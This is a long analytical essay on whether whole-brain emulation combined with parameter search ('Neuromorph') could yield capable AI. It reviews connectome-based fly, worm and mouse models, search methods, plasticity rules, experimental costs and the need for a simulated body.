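Brunton's group made such a comparison in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the worm's 302-neuron network, with its settings fixed, to a simulated fly's body. An artificial neural network fed the fly's sensations into the worm's network and translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Deep reinforcement learning adjusted the artificial network until the simulated fly walked well, copying a real fly's gait, even though worms have no legs.

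All the learning took place in the added network. Brunton's group thought a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they hadn't tested this, and an eLife reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer noted that worms move by rhythmic bending, so their wiring may supply a rhythm useful for walking. A third suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

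The experiment still shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. With enough adjustable numbers, training can get a simple behaviour out of almost any network that has some activity in it. This matters for *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which reports the nearest thing to Neuromorph that anyone has tried with a fly. Jin, Zhu and colleagues kept the fly's map as the structure of a network and used deep reinforcement learning to make it control a simulated body, which moved stably in a range of tasks. A trained network with a fly's wiring can therefore move a simulated fly's body, but the worm's wiring, with a trained network around it, could make one walk too.

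Kokotajlo wouldn't necessarily object to a sphinx. But if a random network would have done just as well as the scanned one, the builders might as well skip the scan and train an ordinary neural network.

### The male map, and attempts at learning

The brain model by Shiu and colleagues has no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord controls the legs and wings. Wei-Chung Lee's group, which mapped a nerve cord, said in Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* that without connecting the cord to the brain, it is hard to understand how information reaches the body. A model with both a brain and a nerve cord could in principle replace some of the controllers that Eon borrowed.

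Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the finished map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map has 125 million synaptic connections, according to Google Research. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of it to video games, often using AI tools to write the code. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) describes one simulated fly that parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts and another that danced to a pop song. These are more jokes than experiments, and without a comparison network nobody can tell how much the fly's wiring contributed to these results.

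Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, tried to make the simulated fly learn by connecting the model to the shooting game Doom. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, a report on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, each frame becomes 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the fly's light-sensing cells. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning. This changes the strengths of almost 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that stores learned associations.

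The simulated fly has killed an enemy, but Wormuth doubts that it has learned that killing helps it win. There is no evidence that it survives longer with practice, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a signal with a reward or punishment. Real flies do this easily. A hobby project is weak evidence about what a serious attempt could achieve, but it shows that a complete map and a plausible place for learning aren't enough on their own to produce learning.

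The more careful fly models keep their connection weights fixed throughout a run, so a simulated fly responds to its thousandth taste of sugar exactly as it did to its first, apart from any random variation in the input. Hunger and tiredness make no difference either. So far, simulating the wiring has produced a set of reflex-like responses: sugar makes the fly feed, a bitter taste stops it feeding, and dust makes it clean its antennae.

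Computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating a fly. PlayGround.ru reports that one version of the male fly runs in real time on a computer with eight processor cores. Running Shah's search with 10,000 flies instead of worms would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP for the neurons and would have cost around $1,700 at his 2021 price. Anyone with a promising set of plasticity rules could therefore test them cheaply on a fly before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a human brain-year.

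## Searching for the missing parameters

Shiu and colleagues had to choose only one number for their fly model. The builders of a human Neuromorph would have to determine the properties of every type of neuron, the rules of plasticity and, unless they grouped the synapses, 170 trillion connection strengths. Kokotajlo left this work to a search, which could use either selection or gradient descent. The two methods need very different information.

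Selection needs only a score for each brain, so nobody has to work out why one brain did better than another.

Gradient descent needs a slope for every parameter, which is how much the score would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each slope can be measured by nudging the parameter and running the simulation again, but this takes an extra run for each parameter. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes together. It starts from the error at the end of the simulation and works backwards one step at a time, calculating how much each earlier state contributed to that error.

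With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated year has

3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 10,000 steps per second ≈ 3 × 10^11 steps.

The backward pass needs the brain's state at every time step. A single snapshot of the synapses would fill about 5.4 petabytes, so nobody could store them all. But the computer could save a few snapshots and recalculate the rest. If it repeatedly split the year in half, it would need to hold only about 38 snapshots at a time. It would also have to simulate about 19 extra years, which is a large but not absurd amount of computing.

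The bigger problem is that small effects compound. A disturbance that grows by 0.01 per cent at each step will be 2.7 times larger after a second and about 10^26 times larger after a minute. If it shrinks by 0.01 per cent instead, almost nothing will be left after a minute. Over a year, most slopes would be either enormous or too close to zero to use.

### Fitting one neuron at a time

Modellers have used selection to fit models of single neurons for decades. They usually know a neuron's shape and roughly which ion channels it has, but not the density of each channel in each part of the membrane. They used to adjust the densities by hand and judge the results by eye. To automate this, they needed a formula to score the results. This is difficult because a real neuron never responds to the same current in quite the same way twice, so a model that copied one recording exactly would also copy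 its noise.

Druckmann, Banitt and colleagues (2007), in *A Novel Multiple Objective Optimization Framework for Constraining Conductance-Based Neuron Models*, compared features of the response instead, such as the number of pulses and their width. They measured each error against the neuron's own variability:

error = |model's value − average recorded value| / spread of the recorded values

Druckmann and colleagues compared candidates feature by feature instead of adding the errors into a single score. One candidate beat another only if it did better on at least one feature and no worse on any other. A genetic algorithm then bred the best candidates, with random changes that became smaller over time. To keep the population varied, they also marked down candidates that were too similar to one another. The method produced good matches for two classes of inhibitory neuron from the cortex.

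Modellers now have ready-made software for this, such as BluePyOpt. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* used it to fit five types of neuron for a model of part of the thalamus, then checked the results against responses to currents left out of the fitting.

Genetic algorithms work poorly when there are many parameters. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Jaxley*, which introduces a simulator that can backpropagate through detailed neuron models. On a neuron with 19 free parameters, gradient descent and a genetic algorithm needed about the same number of rounds, although the genetic algorithm ran ten simulations in each. Letting the channels vary from branch to branch raised the number of free parameters to 1,390. Gradient descent then found a good fit within 100 rounds, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500.

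The advantage grows with the size of the model. For a network of 2,000 detailed neurons and a million synapses, Jaxley took 21 seconds to simulate 200 milliseconds of activity, and 144 seconds to calculate the slopes for all 3.2 million parameters. Estimating those slopes by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

Deistler and colleagues also trained a network of detailed neurons to recognise handwritten digits. It had about 106,000 free parameters and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than an ordinary neural network with the same number of hidden units. After training, the parameters covered much the same range as their random starting values. Yet resetting some of them to those starting values reduced accuracy, in some cases to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Neuromorph's first generation would have the same problem as the reset network,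 because its parameters would have a plausible overall distribution but the wrong individual values.

All these runs are very short. The digit network ran for 10 milliseconds at a time, and the longest recording the researchers fitted lasted one second. They say that training over longer periods is challenging. In their model of the retina, they had to cut off the backward calculation every 50 milliseconds to stop the slopes from exploding or vanishing. A simulated year is about 30 million times as long as their longest recording.

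The size of the brain may be less of an obstacle than the length of the run. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, trained a model of about 67,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex in around 6.5 hours on one GPU. They trained it only on brief responses to moving stripes, but it generalised to natural scenes. If training time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the same training for a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about eight million GPU-hours, or some $17 million at $2 an hour. The result would be a brain-sized model with realistic responses to a few seconds of input. That is a better starting point than randomly guessed parameters, but still far from a year of learning.

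### Training a fly's eye to see movement

The fly's visual system is the best test so far of whether a search can supply what a connectome leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike and that all connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse. This left only 734 free parameters:

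- 65 time constants, which set how quickly each type of cell responds
- 65 resting voltages
- 604 synapse strengths, one for each pair of types that connect.

The researchers trained the model on clips from an animated film, using gradient descent to improve its estimates of how things were moving. A small added network, which could not detect motion by itself, turned the neurons' activity into those estimates. The training used no recordings from living flies. The researchers trained 50 models this way, then compared the simulated neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies.

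Experiments had already established whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark. The median across the trained models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5 cells. Models with the same wiring but random parameters still got most light and dark preferences right but did poorly on the direction of motion. Training wasn't enough when the researchers removed the detailed wiring and kept only which cell types connect to which.

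The trained models disagreed with one another, though. A subtype called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the models it preferred upward motion, in others downward, and in the rest it had no preference. The average errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The models with the correct upward preference had the lowest average error, but it was less than half a per cent below that of the models with a downward preference. A search with a slightly noisy measure of error could easily have missed this difference.

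These models have done worse in later tests. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that no single model gets the preferred direction right for all eight subtypes of T4 and T5, and its researchers had to combine two models to get one that did. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested the models on an illusion in which flies see certain still patterns of light and dark and turn as if the patterns were moving. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would make the fly's mistake with both versions of the pattern, but none did.

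Dhawan also trained an ordinary neural network with the same total number of parameters. Its average error on the test was 1,099, compared with 1,133 for the ten best fly models. A program that always reported no movement would have an error of 1,210. The fly models may have had an advantage, because some of the test clips had probably been in their training data. On this task, the fly's wiring made the model more like a fly but no better at detecting motion. This is the more worrying result for Neuromorph's builders, because they care more about ability than resemblance.

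### Why different parameters give the same output

The disagreement among the 50 models is an example of what biologists call degeneracy, in which different parameters produce the same behaviour. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple case. In its equation, the resistance R and the incoming current I appear only as the product R × I. If R doubles and every incoming synapse becomes half as strong, the voltage doesn't change, so no one could distinguish the two neurons by recording it.

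In larger models the trade-offs are less exact but there are many more of them. One ion channel can compensate for another, or a weaker excitatory input for a weaker inhibitory one. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* describes simulated neurons that behave alike although their channel strengths differ several-fold, about as much as in real neurons of the same kind. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* reports 47 models of a circuit in the hippocampus that all separated similar inputs. The models' synaptic strengths covered a large part of the range searched, and in one model an entire class of neurons never fired.

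Having many acceptable sets of parameters instead of one makes the search easier, but it also makes a good score less reassuring. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) reports that neurons that behave alike in isolation can react in different and unpredictable ways to the same disturbance. Learning changes a brain continually, so two Neuromorphs with equal scores after a day might be very different after a year.

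In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used pairs of artificial networks to study how much extra information it would take to choose between the possible answers. One network, the teacher, stood for a real brain. The other, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They trained the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the neurons they hadn't recorded.

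The full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, concludes that wiring alone often isn't enough to determine the activity, even when the network's task is known, but that recordings from a small group of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns in it), not on the size of the network. A thousand neurons that always rise and fall together have one pattern. Student networks that weren't given the wiring failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

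Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the method on two fly circuits, one for movement in larvae and one for the adult's sense of direction. Nobody knows how many independent patterns a whole human brain has, but it presumably has far more than either circuit. Recovering the parameters is harder than predicting activity. In simulations of retina-like circuits, *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) reports reliable recovery of around 500 free parameters with plenty of data, but more difficulty with larger numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that passive recordings often can't determine the parameters, and recommend experiments that stimulate or silence chosen cells.

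For Neuromorph, any set of parameters that learns well is enough. Its builders could still use recordings to narrow the search, since a simulated brain with roughly human activity is more likely to learn than one that is silent or having a seizure.

### Too many unspecified choices

Shah's objection that the proposal leaves too much open applies even before the search starts, because someone must first decide what the parameters are. Shah's list included the sensory inputs, the hormones, the age of the brain, and how the neurons should connect, whether at random with a realistic average or in a more precise pattern. It also included how to generate a new random brain, which might require simulating the way DNA builds one. If hormone levels depend on the rest of the body, the simulation might have to include the body as well.

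The arithmetic supports Shah's view that trying every option would use up the budget. Ten independent decisions with ten options each give ten billion combinations, so trying each combination just once would take the whole budget.

The builders wouldn't have to search for where the nerves from the eyes and ears enter the brain, because a scan would show it. Fly researchers have also made progress by taking values from earlier work. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a model of 172,433 neurons that kept all the published settings of the earlier fly brain model. The researchers added, without any search, a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses, and the simulated fly learned to turn away from an odour. It is harder to say whether an adult or an infant brain is the better starting point. Adult wiring has more structure, but much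 of that structure came from experience and may be useless or even a hindrance once random synapse strengths have replaced the learned ones.

#### Do networks tend to work?

Kokotajlo first replied that neural networks "want to work". He argued that because ordinary networks are simple, the many designs the search would try must include something like them.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) provides good evidence for a version of this reply. It describes an artificial network wired according to the map of the male fly's nervous system, with simple units in place of the neurons and the strengths of all 25.6 million connections set by training. One copy learned to add numbers with totals up to 100 and got 92.8 per cent of new sums right on average. Another learned to match short English descriptions to pairs of touch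 and movement signals from the fly's legs. It passed a strict test 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

Flies did not evolve to do either task, so the network was far more adaptable than it had to be. Cho and colleagues also rewired the map at random, while keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. The rewired versions still got 67.9 per cent of the sums right and passed 44.2 per cent of the language tests. Kokotajlo was therefore right that even badly wired networks can learn, but the gap between these scores and the original network's suggests that a real brain's wiring helps.

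But these networks learned by gradient descent, over runs as short as 64 steps for the sums. Networks may "want to work" mostly because of this training method, which works out which way each connection should change. A Neuromorph with random plasticity rules has no such guidance during its year. A design resembling an ordinary neural network may well exist among the possible settings, but the search still has to find it.

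#### Is the genome too small to hide anything complicated?

Kokotajlo's second reply was that human genes have room only for general rules. The whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits. It takes 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so a list of the targets of 170 trillion synapses would need about

170 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 6 × 10^15 bits,

a million times more than the whole genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

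So far this supports Kokotajlo, but Zador drew a nearly opposite lesson from it. Many animals can walk, hunt or hide soon after birth, with little time to learn, so their short genomes must contain very good rules. In Zador's account, evolution found those rules over a vast number of generations, and they are why animals learn so quickly from so little experience. Even if only 1 per cent of the human genome concerned the brain, that would be 62 million bits, far more than the roughly 33 bits that ten billion blind trials can determine.

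The rules are also short only because they rely on the cell's chemistry. A gene specifies a protein, and chemistry determines how that protein folds and spreads, and which molecules it sticks to or repels. A simulator without that chemistry would need its own rules to get the same result, and those might be much longer.

The scan helps Neuromorph here more than the genetic argument does. It shows the result of brain development, including the types of cells, their positions and their typical connections. The builders can copy these without knowing how the genes produced them. They still have to find whatever leaves no clear trace in a scan, above all the learning rules, and it's at least possible that those are simple.

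### How much a search could find out

Suppose the computer copies the single best brain of each generation and discards the rest. Choosing one out of 100,000 supplies at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

of information about which settings work. Over 100,000 generations, this comes to about 1.7 million bits. The true amount would be lower, since some winners would owe their place to luck.

At 10 bits per parameter, enough to pick one of about 1,000 values, 1.7 million bits could determine roughly 170,000 parameters. That would be plenty for the model of the fly's visual system, which has 734, but far too few to set human synapses individually, because there would be one bit for every 100 million synapses. Grouping the synapses by type, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, might not be enough either. If a human brain had 3,000 types of neuron, and the same share of possible pairs of types were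 connected as in the fly model, the search would have to find about 1.3 million connection strengths. The search could determine general rules, but the simulated brains would have to set their own synapses by learning.

Other ways of breeding raise the limit. If the better half of each generation survives, selection supplies up to one bit per brain, or 100,000 bits per generation and 10^10 over the whole search. Recombination makes it possible to use this information by bringing together improvements that appeared in different brains. For example, a new brain can take its cell properties from one parent and its learning rule from another. This works only if each part is useful separately. If a learning rule succeeds only with the cell properties it evolved alongside, a brain that inherits one without the other loses the benefit.

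Unlike evolution, the builders could also copy the winner at the end of its year, with everything it has learned. The next generation would then start with a year's experience, and selection would no longer have to supply that information.

Backpropagation avoids this limit because each backward pass gives a slope for every parameter. Where it fails, a computer can estimate slopes by scoring many slightly different copies of the simulated brain. But 100,000 scores give the slope in at most 100,000 independent directions, so this method too works only if the builders have reduced the brain to a modest number of parameters.

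Time limits the search more than information does. A detailed model is estimated to run at about five times real time at most. At that speed, 100,000 successive generations of one simulated year each would take 20,000 years, and a five-year project would complete only 25. Copying one winner per generation would gain the project about 415 bits of information. More computers would hardly help, since a population ten times larger adds only about three bits per generation.

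Shorter trials would make the search much faster. It would take 55 years with one simulated day per generation, and a little over two years with one simulated hour. Many brains could be rejected within a few simulated seconds because they stay silent or fire uncontrollably. But an hour is too short to show whether a brain can learn things that take a child a year, so a search that tests only the first hour would favour brains that perform well early, even if they can't learn such things.

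### What the score should reward

The builders would also have to choose how to score the brains, and that choice might matter as much as the computing. If the score rewards only intelligent behaviour, every brain in the first generation will probably get zero, leaving no basis for selection. The builders would need to give credit for smaller achievements, such as stable activity, responses that depend on the input, or correct guesses about what the senses will report next. Predicting the next input is attractive because it gives a result at every moment instead of once at the end of the year, and because gradient descent can work on short stretches of the task.

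Each of these scores has loopholes. A brain can be stable because it ignores its senses, and it can predict its input well by sitting still in a dark corner of the virtual world. Using several scores at once, as Druckmann and colleagues did for single neurons, makes it harder for a brain to score well by exploiting one loophole. But their method could compare the model with recordings of real neurons, and there is no recording of a successful Neuromorph.

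Rewarding performance at the end of the year could also produce brains that score well without learning anything. Over many generations in the same virtual world, selection could build the right responses into their starting wiring, much as a fly is born ready to clean its antennae. To select for learning, the builders would have to change the world and its tasks between generations and score each brain on how much it improved during the year.

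## What a simulated year could teach

Scoring brains on how much they improve only works if they can improve within a year. Kokotajlo thought they might, because children "start off with randomly connected neurons too, but they learn". Children do learn, but developmental neuroscientists have found that newborns already have most of the brain's large-scale wiring, and a year later they still can't do very much.

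### The wiring a newborn starts with

The most direct evidence comes from zebrafish. At six days old, they turn and swim to follow a moving pattern, a reflex that keeps them in place in a stream. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, raised some of these fish in complete darkness. Over 30 trials, the median score of the dark-raised fish was 94.9 per cent correct turns, against 96.7 per cent for fish raised normally. The dark-raised fish already had a median of 94 per cent on the first trial, when they had never seen anything before.

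The researchers also kept other fish in a drug that blocks neurons from firing, from 36 hours after fertilisation until day six, while most of the nervous system was forming. After the researchers washed the drug out, these fish could still see, swim and steer, and they followed the pattern with 75 to 90 per cent accuracy. Brain imaging showed neurons already tuned to particular directions of movement. The treated fish swam less than half as often as normal ones, probably in part because the treatment had deformed their bodies.

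Something similar happens in mice, at least anatomically. Mice that lack a protein called Munc18-1 never release chemical signals at their synapses. *MUNC18–1 gene abnormalities are involved in neurodevelopmental disorders through defective cortical architecture* reports that their cortex still forms normal layers, fibre pathways and synapses. These mice die at birth, so nobody could test whether the wiring worked.

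In human babies, researchers have to rely on MRI. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates is selectively modified* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examined scans of 73 babies less than a day old. On average, activity in each area of the visual cortex had a correlation of 0.29 with activity in the matching area of the other hemisphere, compared with 0.19 for neighbouring areas and 0.04 for distant ones. The areas also formed three groups, which stayed much the same over the following weeks. In a larger sample, the cortex was thicker in babies who had spent longer outside the womb, but the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, depended mainly on time spent in the womb.

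Some of this early wiring is in place years before the child learns the skill that uses it. Humans invented reading too recently to have evolved a brain area for it, but most readers use the same patch of visual cortex to recognise words. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) found that in the first week of life this patch already had stronger links to the language areas than neighbouring patches did. *Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* reports that links between areas that process faces and voices predicted how attentive babies were to faces four months later.

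These scans show which regions are active together, not which neurons connect. They also don't completely separate the effects of genes from those of experience, because a baby's brain has been active for months before birth. Waves of spontaneous firing in the retina, for instance, help refine the visual system before the eyes have seen anything. Activity matters more in mammals than in fish, according to *Functional Integration of Newborn Neurons in the Zebrafish Optic Tectum*. But even fish larvae that spent some time in the dark were still worse at hunting long afterwards.

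Neuromorph's builders could copy the brain's large-scale layout from their scan, but they would draw the strengths of its synapses at random, and no child starts that way. Before the simulated brain could begin to learn as a baby does, it would have to correct those strengths, using plasticity rules that were also partly guesses.

### What a one-year-old can do

If the repair took no time and the simulated brain learned exactly as fast as a child, then after a simulated year it could do what a typical one-year-old can. A child of that age can pull itself up to stand, walk while holding on to furniture, pick up a crumb between finger and thumb, and look for a toy it has just seen hidden. It knows its parents, understands "no" and a few other words, and may say one or two. It can't form a sentence, follow a story, count or plan an afternoon.

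That would be an extraordinary scientific result and would easily justify continuing the run, but it wouldn't be transformative in Kokotajlo's sense. He expected the search to favour brains that played games and predicted text, and a simulated brain wouldn't have to spend its year as a baby does. But no human brain with ordinary learning rules has learned to read within a year of birth, so the search would have to find something that learns much faster than a child.

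### From seconds to weeks

Learning depends on several kinds of plasticity, which operate at very different speeds.

| Process | Typical timescale | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term plasticity | Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse briefly weakens or strengthens with repeated use |
| Long-term potentiation and depression | Minutes to hours, with effects that can last for days or more | The strength of an existing synapse |
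| Structural plasticity | Minutes to weeks | Synapses appear and disappear, and branches grow or shrink |
| Consolidation | Hours to years, much of it during sleep | Some recent changes become stable while others fade |

The slower processes depend on more complicated chemistry, and neuroscientists understand them less well. Consolidation, for example, requires cells to make new proteins, and lack of sleep disrupts it. A simulation that skipped sleep to reduce computing time might therefore retain very little of what it had learned.

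The more complex of the two compute scenarios by Zanichelli and colleagues includes only the first row of this table, and the simpler one includes none of it. Their minimum standard for an emulation requires much more, including the growth and loss of connections.

The main obstacle to including lasting changes was knowing which learning rule to use, not the extra arithmetic. At one pulse a second per synapse, a basic rule that takes 100 operations per pulse adds about 5 per cent to the 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for event-driven simulation. More elaborate rules track calcium inside each synapse between pulses. At ten operations per update, 100 updates a second would add about 50 per cent, while 1,000 updates a second would bring the total to roughly six times the original. A search would have enough computing power for any of these rules.

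### A rule for timing

The best-known candidate is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP. A synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's pulse minus the time of the sending neuron's pulse. In the standard version, the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt is positive,

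Δw = −A₋ × e^(−|Δt|/τ) if Δt is negative.

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the largest possible changes, and τ sets how close together the pulses must be.

In this example, τ = 20 milliseconds, A₊ = 0.0100 and A₋ = 0.0105, and strength is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse gains 0.0100 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.0061. Fifty such pairs raise a synapse from 0.50 to about 0.80. If the order is reversed, each pair subtracts 0.0064, and 50 pairs lower the synapse from 0.50 to about 0.18. If the sending neuron fires 40 milliseconds before the receiving one, each pair adds only 0.0014.

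A₋ is slightly larger than A₊ so that a synapse slowly weakens when its two neurons fire independently, since positive and negative gaps are then equally common. Without this or a similar limit, strengthening can reinforce itself, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more often just after the sending one, which strengthens the synapse further.

The rule can fail when both neurons fire quickly. If each fires 50 times a second and the receiving neuron is always 10 milliseconds behind, each of its pulses comes 10 milliseconds after one pulse from the sending neuron and 10 milliseconds before the next. With the same values as before, the gain of 0.0061 and the loss of 0.0064 nearly cancel, so the rule predicts a slight weakening. Real cortical synapses usually grow stronger when both cells fire this fast. Modellers have fixed this particular problem with rules that calculate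 the change from three or more pulses together, or from the flow of calcium.

Spike timing alone can't link an action to a reward that arrives two seconds later, because by then the exponential term has shrunk to e^(−100), or about 10^−43. Modellers usually add a temporary mark at recently active synapses, which a later burst of dopamine turns into a lasting change. This adds more free parameters, such as how long the mark lasts and which neurons receive the dopamine.

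### What it would cost to measure the rules

Modellers fitted these rules mostly to slices of brain tissue or cultured cells that they had stimulated in a few standard ways. Nobody knows whether the rules also hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. To find out, an experimenter would have to follow individual synapses in an intact animal over hours or days while recording the signals that reached them. Destructive scans can't do this.

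The 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation describes a way around this. Technicians would grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and record the molecules inside. Each sample would show only the moment at which it was preserved, but many samples preserved at different times could show how a change unfolds on average. The memo estimates running costs of $30 to $100 per measurement, not including equipment.

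| Measurements | Microscopes | Approximate cost over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

The neurons need one to three months to mature, however much money is available. According to the memo, a million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rule regardless of its neighbours, but 100 million or more might be needed if context matters.

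A million measurements looks low. With 3,000 types of neuron, that allows about 333 per type, which may be plenty for a simple rule. But if the rule depends on the types at both ends of a synapse, there are up to 9 million combinations, and most would get no measurement. A hundred million measurements would allow about 11 per combination.

Molecular simulation could replace some of these experiments. It records every molecule at every moment, so it might need 10 to 100 times fewer trials. With current methods, though, one trial would cost $20,000 to $2 million by the memo's estimate, because simulating just a few important molecules in a single synapse for ten seconds takes about 2,400 processor-core hours. Even 10,000 trials would cost between $200 million and $20 billion.

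These estimates are rough, but they suggest that Neuromorph's builders shouldn't leave the learning rules to the search. A million measurements would cost less than a third of the $350 million needed to simulate one brain for a year. Even if the measurements only ruled out most of the possible rules, they would be much cheaper than ruling out the same rules by simulating thousands of brains that fail.

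#### How exact do the rules have to be?

Small chemical changes can have large effects on learning. The memo's examples include benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair the formation of new memories, and SSRIs, antidepressants that alter how people respond to emotion. Another is a change of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT, which some studies have linked to differences in thinking, although the effect has been hard to reproduce. By contrast, people can lose much of their brain tissue and still think and speak. The memo concludes that a copied person with slightly wrong plasticity rules would probably be coherent but would change over time, much like someone who takes a drug for years.

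That would be a serious defect in a copy of a particular person, but for Neuromorph it is mostly good news. People taking SSRIs still learn well, and nobody would mind if the simulated brain had an unusual temperament. The benzodiazepine example is more worrying, because these drugs act mainly on one kind of receptor, yet a high dose can leave a person awake and talking but unable to remember any of it the next day. A simulation with a comparable error would seem healthy in every short test but remember nothing from its simulated year.

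### A body and a world

A brain normally receives signals constantly that depend on what it has just done. Turning the head changes what the eyes see, and reaching for a cup leads to the feeling of touching it. Much of what a baby learns in its first year is how its actions affect what it senses, and it couldn't learn this from recorded input alone.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein showed how much this can matter by harnessing pairs of kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both saw much the same scenes. The walking kittens learned to use sight to place their paws and avoid drops, but the carried kittens did not. The carried kittens caught up within days once they could move freely, which suggests that they had learned more from watching than the first tests showed.

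Shutting off a sense does more damage. Cats and monkeys deprived of sight in one eye early in life develop an abnormal visual cortex. Barabási and colleagues point out that the open eye competes with the closed one for space there, so the damage may come partly from the open eye taking over and not just from missing input. Adults also do badly without stimulation. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid students to lie in a small room wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs over their hands. Most gave up within a few days, and many had trouble thinking clearly or began to hallucinate. A simulated brain with no input for a year would probably fare worse, and its builders might wrongly blame the result on bad parameters.

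Views differ on how realistic the body must be. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one view, that reflexes and motor skills are so closely fitted to a person's limbs and muscles that a copied brain would need a copy of its own body. The opposing view is that any body that gives useful feedback would do, provided the brain can adapt, since people remain themselves after losing limbs or receiving artificial cochleas. The second view seems clearly right for Neuromorph, because the brain has no old skills to preserve.

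Existing software is good enough for a crude start. MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics, simulates joints and collisions quickly and can run on GPUs. OpenSim models human muscles and bones in more detail. Neither simulates hunger, smell, pain or the hormones that make a baby want things, so the builders would have to add at least rough substitutes for some of these.

Other people are harder to simulate. Babies learn language, and much else, from adults who respond to them. If a simulated baby were awake for ten hours a day, a human carer paid $15 an hour could keep it company all year for about $55,000, which is trivial next to the computing bill. But this would work only if the simulation ran in real time. At five times that speed, the baby would hear the carer speak very slowly and wait five times as long for each reply. An artificial carer could keep up, but a program able to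 bring up a child would already be most of what Neuromorph was meant to produce.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the lack of a body will seriously hinder brain-like AI. He expects programmers to manage with videos, books and virtual environments, plus a little experience of handling real objects at the end. The kittens that recovered in a few days fit this view quite well. However, Byrnes was writing about learning programs that people had designed and understood. A copy of a brain based on guesswork may depend on the order in which experiences normally arrive, and nobody would know which experiences were safe to skip.

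### From one year to thirty

If adult abilities require an adult's experience, each trial would have to last much longer than a year. Byrnes suggests 15 years might be enough, rather than the usual figure of 30, because the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and haven't spent every minute learning efficiently. This table uses Kokotajlo's rounded 10^25 FLOP per brain-year and the memo's central estimates of cost and speed.

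| | 1 year | 15 years | 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per brain | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Brains that 10^35 FLOP would cover | 10 billion | 670 million | 330 million |
| Cost per brain in real time | $350 million | $5.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Duration at five times real time | 73 days | 3 years | 6 years |
| Cost per brain at five times real time | $70 million | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |

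The longer upbringing multiplies the total computation by 15 or 30, far less than the uncertainty about how detailed the neurons must be. The calendar time it takes is a much more serious problem. At five times real time, a five-year project could raise only one generation to the age of 25, with no time left to learn from the results.

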